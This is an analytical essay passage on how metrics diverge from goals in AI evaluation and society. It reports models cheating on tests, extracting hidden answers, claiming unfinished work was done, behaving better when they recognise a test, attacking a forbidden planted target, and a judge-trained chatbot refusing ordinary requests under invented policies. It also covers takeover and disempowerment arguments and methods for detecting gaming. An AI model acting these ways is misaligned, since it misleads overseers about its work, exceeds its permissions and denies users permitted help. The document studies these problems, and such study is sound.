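A repair can also pass sound tests and still be one that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 human repairs that the projects had adopted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR measured the models against 68% rather than 100%. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%.

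Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were only badly written, while others broke something else or failed to fix the fault.

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a repair after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later ones may do better. Approval by maintainers seemed to be rising about ten points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their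 release.

For 27 problems, the maintainers also reviewed some repairs that had failed the tests, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable repair. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the sample was small and came from three projects. The maintainers could also reject a working repair because of its style, while OpenAI's engineers judged only whether the tests were fair.

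### Three estimates for one model

METR also estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested the same way. METR defines cheating as using bugs in the test environment or methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

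| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

These three numbers all come from the same attempts by Sol. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had reached at least 16 hours. A manager who saw only one of Sol's numbers could conclude that it had fallen behind the earlier model or that it was far ahead, depending on which number it was.

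Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for stolen answers. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success under all three rules.

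METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Giving a model more time to reason may increase cheating as well as ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit faulty tasks more often when they reasoned longer, with large differences between models.

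### Work that looks finished

Many tasks have no automatic test, so a person or another AI has to judge the result. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on such work. On long, difficult tasks, the models often skipped the hardest parts, said they had finished and played down any problems. The author calls this *apparent-success-seeking* and suspects it comes from training on tasks where graders couldn't easily check the result. The author doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage.

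In one case the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still ran the old code.

In another project, several copies of a model worked separately to raise a number, and one got a much better result by cheating. The author asked another copy to describe and combine their approaches. That copy didn't clearly point out the cheating, though it did so immediately when asked, and the author wasted time improving a combination that was partly worthless.

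Redwood Research also reports that AI reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating "accomplish less but look better". A company that kept only the highest-rated attempts could therefore end up with worse work than if it had chosen at random.

These are one person's observations, without a controlled comparison. The author chose unusually hard tasks and let the models run unsupervised for a long time. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming will probably see much less of the behaviour. The author gives a 70% chance that it will be greatly reduced on comparable work within a year, but expects it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

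### How recognizing a test can improve a safety score

Developers also measure how often a model misbehaves, and publish many of the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. The Redwood article argues that Anthropic's system cards made Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sound better behaved than they were in use, and suggests that the company may have partly fitted the models to its own measures.

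Safety scores can also improve because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 10% of its developer's tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 18%. If the next model recognizes 60% of them, the measured rate will fall to 8%, even though users will see as much misbehaviour as before.

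Models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it finds a random test record more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show whether models think about being tested when unprompted, or whether they act on it.

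Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do something harmful because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The trained models took far fewer covert actions in tests, but they also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and they were less likely to act covertly when they reasoned this way. Part of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

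### Safety results in 2026

In several 2026 system cards, safety scores rose together with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), but also mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic described Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so counting how often a model mentions a test underestimates its awareness.

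The most detailed numbers are for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "our most aligned model". One test behind this claim followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI gave models similar problems and planted a tempting target that the models had no permission to attack. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

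| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Bad outcomes in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the improvement was largest in tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident and smaller in more realistic ones. It argues that OpenAI probably suppressed particular faults without removing their cause. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the planted-target test, and that it wrote several of its other tests after Astra's training ended. A more innocent possibility is that leaving a forbidden target alone is easier than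 judging unclear permissions in an office.

Apollo Research also tested Astra, over three days. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI writes that developers can treat tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests.

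### Separating better conduct from recognized tests

OpenAI responded to this concern by comparing the two models on only the simulated coding tasks in which neither voiced any awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on those tasks, compared with 53% fewer on all the simulated coding tasks. If voiced awareness explained the improvement, the gap should have shrunk. Awareness also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the planted-target test, Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap worked and still attacked in more than half of its attempts.

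The comparison can't rule out that a model recognized a test without saying so. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than that of earlier models, so the absence of any mention of a test is weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognize it.

Researchers can try to change a model's internal activity so that it no longer recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers have trained the difference into the model themselves.

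Anthropic applied a similar method to Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi quotes the company's finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might therefore assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. But it offered another explanation, that the model may recognize suspicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests. If so, it would do the same with real requests, and suppressing this step would make the model look worse than it is.

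Other studies disagree about how much awareness of being tested matters. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got higher safety scores. This correlation is hard to interpret because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when a reasoning model said it was in a test, this had little effect on what it did.

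Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers count different things as evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that they should separate a model's belief that it is in a safety test from a belief that it is in a skills test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness.

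A test can also exaggerate a model's danger, which may have happened when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks whose instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had called real systems simulated before attacking them. The institute is running further experiments to find out how much suspecting a simulation affects Astra's actions.

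A falling misbehaviour rate is hard to interpret even when the developer reports it honestly. After the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR added that it could be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

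## Arguments that AI could repeat the pattern across a society

Someone who doubts an AI model's test score can check it by writing new questions or reading through what the model did. Some researchers worry that a whole society could lose the ability to check reported results, which would keep improving while people lost control over their own future. Nobody has observed this, so the case for it rests on arguments, and some steps in those arguments have been tested better than others.

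### Optimizing what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob judge whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants can't learn this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. From this difference, Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows:

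1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily and soon.
2. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so these goals advance faster than others.
3. Companies and governments therefore give AI systems proxies for what people want, such as profit or a low number of complaints.
4. At first the proxies and the aims improve together, but later they diverge.
5. People notice and repair the proxies until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning. After that, the repairs also rely on AI that pursues something measurable.
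6. By then, reversing course is too hard, because countries that slow down fall behind and the AI systems work against large-scale repairs.

In one of his examples, AI helps the police reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually it does this by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

The steps up to the divergence between metric and goal have precedents in banks, schools and AI training. The new claim is that attempts to correct the problem would stop working. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would get richer for a while and the AI systems would be optimizing partly for the appearance of prosperity.

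In a discussion below the essay, Christiano suggested that developers could train AI to take actions that people would rate as acceptable if they watched them on video. He thinks this could stop robots from killing anyone. But the videos might still look fine after people had lost control, because the problem would involve facts too complicated to show on video. Asked about reversing such changes in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that AI systems would by then be doing most of the world's work and wouldn't want people to undo the changes.

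### Losing the leverage that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.

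If AI does most of the work, companies and governments need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. They expect competition to push each company and government to replace people, even if none of them wants the overall result. One system also can't easily make up for the failure of another. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people depend on that government even though it no longer needs them.

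GDP could keep growing while households lose influence over the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. Decades later it produces 300, of which households buy 90 and AI companies use most of the rest to build more computers. Households are 29% better off, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 30%, which gives them less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. If AI companies then bid up land and energy until households' money bought half as much, households would get only 45 units, fewer than at the start. That would be *absolute disempowerment*, even though GDP would still be high.

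This differs from Christiano's scenario, in which the police suppress complaints and the complaint count misleads anyone who reads it as a sign of good policing. GDP in the example is accurate, but it was a good guide to people's welfare only while the economy needed people. The remedies also differ, because Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

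### How a regulator could lose sight of bad service

An invented case shows how Christiano's steps could fit together. An insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year, some of them wrongly. The regulator can't review them all, so it judges insurers by how many of their customers complain to the regulator.

| Stage | Valid claims refused | Complaints to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| People handle complaints | 1,000 | 100 |
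| AI answers complaints faster | 800 | 60 |
| AI learns to keep complaints from the regulator | 1,500 | 30 |

At first the AI finds overlooked documents and corrects mistakes within hours, so the metric and the aim improve together. Then the insurer starts to reward it for every complaint that ends without reaching the regulator. The AI tries thousands of replies and keeps whatever works, such as a small voucher, a request for another form or a confident explanation that the refusal was correct. Because refusals now cause less trouble for the insurer, the insurer refuses more valid claims.

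Another AI writes the insurer's report, which correctly shows a 70% fall in complaints. The regulator uses its own AI to summarize such reports, and ministers judge the regulator by the total number of complaints, so each of them sees an improvement. Some customers who accepted a wrongful refusal may even rate the service highly.

An independent check would still work at this point. If the regulator had people re-examine 200 randomly chosen refusals, they would find about 30 mistakes, compared with 16 at the previous stage. The scenario can continue only if that check is never done or fails. Perhaps nobody orders it, the reviewers rely on an AI with the same faults, or the cases are too complicated for people to judge. The last seems unlikely for home insurance but more plausible for a financial system run mostly by AI.

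Kulveit and colleagues' argument would apply even if the check succeeded. Suppose the insurer earned most of its money from AI-run businesses and the government depended on taxes from AI profits. Both would know that the insurer was cheating households, but neither would lose much by ignoring it. Households could still vote, so the outcome would depend on whether elections still had any effect.

### What makes a society more vulnerable than a company

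Wells Fargo's employees took years to invent their tricks and teach them to one another. A company that uses the same AI everywhere can apply a successful trick to all its customers at once. Kulveit and colleagues note that people were slow to learn the dangers of spam and social media addiction, and they expect AI to create new dangers faster than people can learn to recognize them.

AI could also influence the people whose answers serve as a check. Wells Fargo's employees tampered with customer surveys, but an AI that shapes what people read and want might not need to falsify anything, because people would honestly say they were satisfied. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge it, so they may never feel that they have lost anything, and boycotts, public consultations and elections may fail to correct the problem.

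That is a serious problem for any check that relies on asking people. But it also makes the claim hard to disprove, since contented people would count as evidence for it. Checks that don't depend on people's feelings, such as counting deaths or unpaid claims, would be harder to undermine this way.

A society run largely by AI would also have fewer insiders who could speak up. Employees supplied much of what the public knows about Wells Fargo and Facebook. In government, officials and soldiers can question or refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that restraint. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thought the most likely dangerous situation was one in which very few people understood the most important fields. AI systems may leave fuller records than employees do, but someone must still be allowed to read them and be able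 to understand them.

### What makes a society harder to fool

AI can also make checking easier. In the insurance example, an honest AI could re-examine all 10,000 refusals instead of 200. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, another researcher, Carl Shulman, objected that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo things like Facebook's optimization for clicks. He therefore thought a partly working arrangement would soon lead to either success or a nearly total loss of control. The hopeful outcome requires a checking AI that doesn't share the faults of the AI it checks, and AI reviewers have sometimes given cheating high marks.

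A society also has many measures and isn't run by a single management. An insurer can reduce its complaint count without changing how many people die in hospital or what an opposition party says. A general decline would stay hidden only if many measures failed together. Kulveit and colleagues expect the failures to be related, because the same incentive to replace people affects the economy, culture and the state. That incentive could make all three worse, but some measures might still detect the decline.

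Journalists, lawsuits and a former employee eventually exposed the gaps between metrics and goals at Wells Fargo and Facebook, though at Wells Fargo this took 11 years from managers' first warnings. How useful a correction is after a decade depends largely on whether people can still undo the damage.

Dissatisfied customers can leave a company, but only over problems they notice, and changing banks is easier than changing countries. Christiano expects competition between countries to make matters worse, since a country that restrained AI would lose economic and military power. Tom Davidson, who criticized Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* in August 2025, expects competition within a culture to help. He argues that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. This would work for an addiction that ruins someone's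 career, but less well for a loss that everyone shares.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out organized opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes the problem worse, and they describe a society that moves toward catastrophe without resisting. He expects people to act on what they think AI will do, possibly long before AI can do it, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

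Jedlička has a point, because the scenarios give people little to do except lose influence, but he overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and explain why they expect each to lose force. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, although he thinks most would be poorly directed. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but it could end badly for the people who oppose AI.

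### The dispute over well-behaved AI

Davidson mainly objects that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need AI with the wrong goals or leave a few people in charge of everyone else. Even if wages disappeared, he argues, people would still own companies, AI could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, then agree on how to prevent it. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

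Kulveit replied that formally owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that kings had lost their power through revolts and the threat of more. The example shows that formal authority can remain after real power is lost, but it is poor evidence that this happens quietly.

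Kulveit also expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Davidson asked why that person wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. Part of their disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI can faithfully follow the instructions of a ministry that neglects the public. Whether that AI counts as aligned depends on whose wishes matter.

Kulveit also argued that property owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, and Davidson replied that this is already true. A defender of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. That is a good reason to think losing property would hurt more in a world without wages, but it is not a reason to think governments would take it.

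Davidson constructed the strongest version of the argument he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others sell products based on their models. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Truthful AI remains available, but only a shrinking minority wants it. The GPT-4o update makes the start of this story believable, although OpenAI withdrew it within days.

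Davidson thinks a gradual problem would leave time to respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues answer in their paper that people may not recognize the harm, and that AI may weaken the usual ways of correcting course. Christiano, however, told Shulman that the stage at which people could still act might be brief, and that an outright takeover by AI might follow within about a year. But he also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay describes how he thinks failure would happen, rather than what he thinks is most likely.

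### Which premises have evidence

A scenario can show that a sequence of events makes sense and suggest what to measure, but it can't show how likely the sequence is. If each of Christiano's six steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before it, there would be a 26% chance that all six were right. At 95% for each step, the chance would be 74%. Fairly small disagreements about the steps can therefore lead to very different conclusions. Other sequences could also lead to the same outcome, so the outcome could be more likely than this particular sequence.

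| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pressure on a metric can damage its aim | Strong, from AI training experiments and cases such as Wells Fargo, though some targets did good |
| AI can learn to win approval at users' expense | Experiments with simulated users, and the GPT-4o update |
| People can miss a divergence for years | Company records, in which outsiders later exposed it |
| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Comparisons with oil-rich states, which differ from other states in many ways |
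| Repairing the metrics becomes too hard for people | No direct test |
| People can no longer reverse the change | No test |

The evidence is weakest where the scenarios go beyond what has happened in companies. Even the comparison with oil-rich states is uncertain. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people built when their work was needed may last after it no longer is.

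Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring a loss of human influence by the share of GDP that comes from AI, the proportion of major business decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest using the complexity of laws as a sign of whether citizens can understand them. These measures would track how much AI does, but not whether people had lost anything by it, a distinction Kulveit and colleagues list among the unsolved questions. If the measures became targets, companies could game them too, for instance by having an employee sign every decision without reading it.

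Politics raises the same difficulty. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend, while visible emergencies distract them from the slow loss of human influence. A researcher could count how often representatives reject the recommendations. But they might reject few because the recommendations are excellent or because they approve them without scrutiny, and somebody would have to judge the recommendations separately to tell which.

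The closest measurements so far come from individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 chatbot conversations. Counting less serious cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some potential to weaken users' control over their beliefs or decisions. The study connects this to Kulveit and colleagues' argument by suggesting that influence could shift before AI replaced anyone, if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone while producing work that reflected human values less well. The study measured the potential for harm in conversations, so it can't show whether small effects on many users add up to a change in an economy or a state.

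## Evidence on ways to reveal the divergence

Nobody has tested a way to detect a whole society losing control over its future. But companies and AI developers have tried several ways to detect when a metric rises while the intended outcome gets worse. Controlled experiments support some of these methods, and others are based on advice.

### A check that nobody optimizes

The most direct safeguard is to measure the aim separately and keep that measurement out of pay and training, as schools do with audit tests. The check must still affect some decisions to be useful, but people start gaming it once they gain by passing it. When Wells Fargo gave credit only for accounts that contained a deposit, employees moved customers' money into them.

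A check can fail even when passing it isn't rewarded. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on scores from small AI judges. A larger "gold" judge labelled the small judges' training examples and later scored the resulting chatbots. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the usual overoptimization followed, and using larger judges only delayed it. When the judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, both the training and gold scores rose, so the training appeared to succeed.

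The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of these chatbots. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on the habits of successful people. In its refusals, it invented a policy that forbade the request and added a note praising itself for refusing. The gold judge kept giving such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick. The chatbot also beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

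The chatbot had trained on scores from a close imitation of the gold judge, though not on the gold judge's own scores. A check therefore must be kept out of training and must also make different mistakes from the metric.

### Random audits of successes

An organization can also examine a random sample of the cases that its metric counts as successes. If a problem affects 2% of these cases, a reviewer has to read 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

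Deterring gaming is harder than detecting it. Suppose gaming earns an employee a $250 bonus and auditors examine 2% of cases. Gaming still pays on average unless getting caught costs the employee more than $12,250 on top of the lost bonus. A small audit can therefore show managers that gaming is happening without giving employees much reason to stop.

An experiment in AI training comes close to a random audit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes training a small language model on school mathematics. The reward depended on how confidently an evaluator answered "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct, and the evaluator was the model itself. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty claims that the answer had to be right.

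When the researchers gave the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. These checks affected the reward, but they were hard to game because the only way to match a known answer is to get it right. Most organizations have no answer key. A customer service auditor, for example, has to use judgement, and a persuasive case file can mislead her.

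### Users left on the old version

Some harm takes longer to appear than a normal A/B test lasts. To catch it, a platform can keep a random group of users, called a *holdout*, on the old version for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that short and long tests rarely give opposite results. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

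That is reassuring about a typical test, but a large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. If 5% of the early decisions were wrong, it would make at least 500 mistakes a year. Two months may also be too short to reveal some kinds of harm. The participants thought reversals were most common for changes to content quality or pricing and for aggressive attempts to earn money from games.

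| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent than in the comparison group after a year |

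In all three cases, a company that trusted the early numbers would have made the wrong choice, even by its own measure of success. However, the participants suspected that companies publish reversals more readily because such results are interesting, and systematic public evidence is scarce.

A holdout reveals harm to users only if someone measures that harm. Facebook asked users about their well-being after it introduced MSI. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout. In another test, the new ranking slightly increased the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction. These results are evidence against the idea that MSI made most users noticeably unhappier. But such comparisons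 would miss harm from angrier posts that people in the holdout also saw.

During a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss any real improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long holdouts end without anyone learning from them and recommends running them only to answer a clear question.

Teams can instead predict long-term effects from early signs, which takes fewer resources, but the prediction can become a target. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60 days. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity at seven days but make it no longer predict activity at 60.

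### Ranking by quality and survey answers

Platforms can also optimize their ranking software for something other than engagement, such as quality ratings from paid reviewers or from software trained on their judgements. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with people from seven large platforms, who generally believed that using many kinds of quality rating increases long-term *retention* (people continuing to come back). The main public support for this belief is the Facebook and YouTube experiments in the table. Sigerson and colleagues cite the same experiments, and several people worked on both papers, so the later paper is not independent confirmation.

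Five of the seven platforms also surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. They surveyed a small random sample and trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using such predictions to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. The case for quality ratings is therefore stronger than the case for surveys.

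Random surveys are harder to game than buttons that are always available. Some Twitter users, for example, have reported other people's posts to promote their own cause. But once a platform ranks posts by predicted survey answers, the prediction becomes another proxy. One platform found a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so strong optimization could favour posts that the model overrates. New survey answers would still reveal this, provided the company didn't rely on the predictions alone.

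Retention is itself a proxy, and the sycophantic version of ChatGPT also raised it. But a company is easier to persuade with evidence that better content can pay for itself.

### Pairing a target with its likely side effect

Managers can pair a target with a measure that should get worse if people meet the target in the wrong way. A hospital with a target for first appointments could also publish delays to follow-up appointments. A software company that counts pull requests could report how many of them a human reviewed.

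Pairing a target with a measure of its side effect has been recommended more than tested. The accounting experiments on surrogation offer some support, but they combined several measures of one strategy and did not test this pairing.

If the second measure also earns a reward, it too can improve without serving the intended goal. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that had to include a reasoning section in its answers. It sometimes left the section empty and still got the reward. The researchers added a reward for length, and some answers then contained more empty sections.

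Pairing also requires someone to foresee the side effect. OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the April 2025 update went wrong.

### Reviewers who can block a release

People who try out a product can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's testers noticed such problems before that update, but the company overruled them. At the time, its tests for problems such as deception mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch.

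In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a model's launch if qualitative signals pointed to problems with its behaviour, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's promise doesn't show that the method works. The company didn't say who could block a launch, and it didn't commit to publishing reviewers' objections. Unless those objections are published, outsiders can't tell a release that nobody objected to from one where managers overruled the reviewers.

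Even good reviewers often seem too cautious. Suppose a company plans 20 releases and two of them are harmful. If reviewers block 80% of the harmful releases and 20% of the others, they will on average block 1.6 harmful releases and 3.6 good ones. Managers would see that most objections delayed something useful, and might start ignoring them. Giving reviewers the power to block releases is worthwhile only if a harmful release does much more damage than a delay.

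### Several reward models instead of one

AI developers can train a chatbot against several reward models, an *ensemble*, in the hope that it can't exploit errors in all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used five models that differed only in their random starting conditions. If, for example, they score a flawed answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all give an honest answer 4.5, the flawed answer has the higher average, 5. The honest answer ranks higher if the developer uses each answer's lowest score. It also ranks higher if the developer subtracts half the variance from the average as a penalty for disagreement, which leaves the flawed answer with 3.

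With these two cautious rules, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling, even with 12,500 answers per question. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the chatbot learned noticeably less.

Later results were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and found that ensembles reduced the problem but didn't remove it. For example, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but about half of the chatbot's answers after training, because the reward models all gave lists higher scores. Rentschler and Roberts used four different models as evaluators and saw the same late collapse as with one.

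Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models as judges may not help. If *J* judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

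Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers were one point better. The judges agree in both cases, so only an outside measurement of quality can distinguish the two.

### Limits on how far a model may move

A KL penalty can postpone a divergence but can't reveal one, and the same is true of the rule that more comparisons justify more movement. How much the penalty helps depends on the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that it helped considerably with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one trained to be cautious. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't stop their chatbots from exploiting the judges. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers, omits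 the penalty because such models need to move far from where they started.

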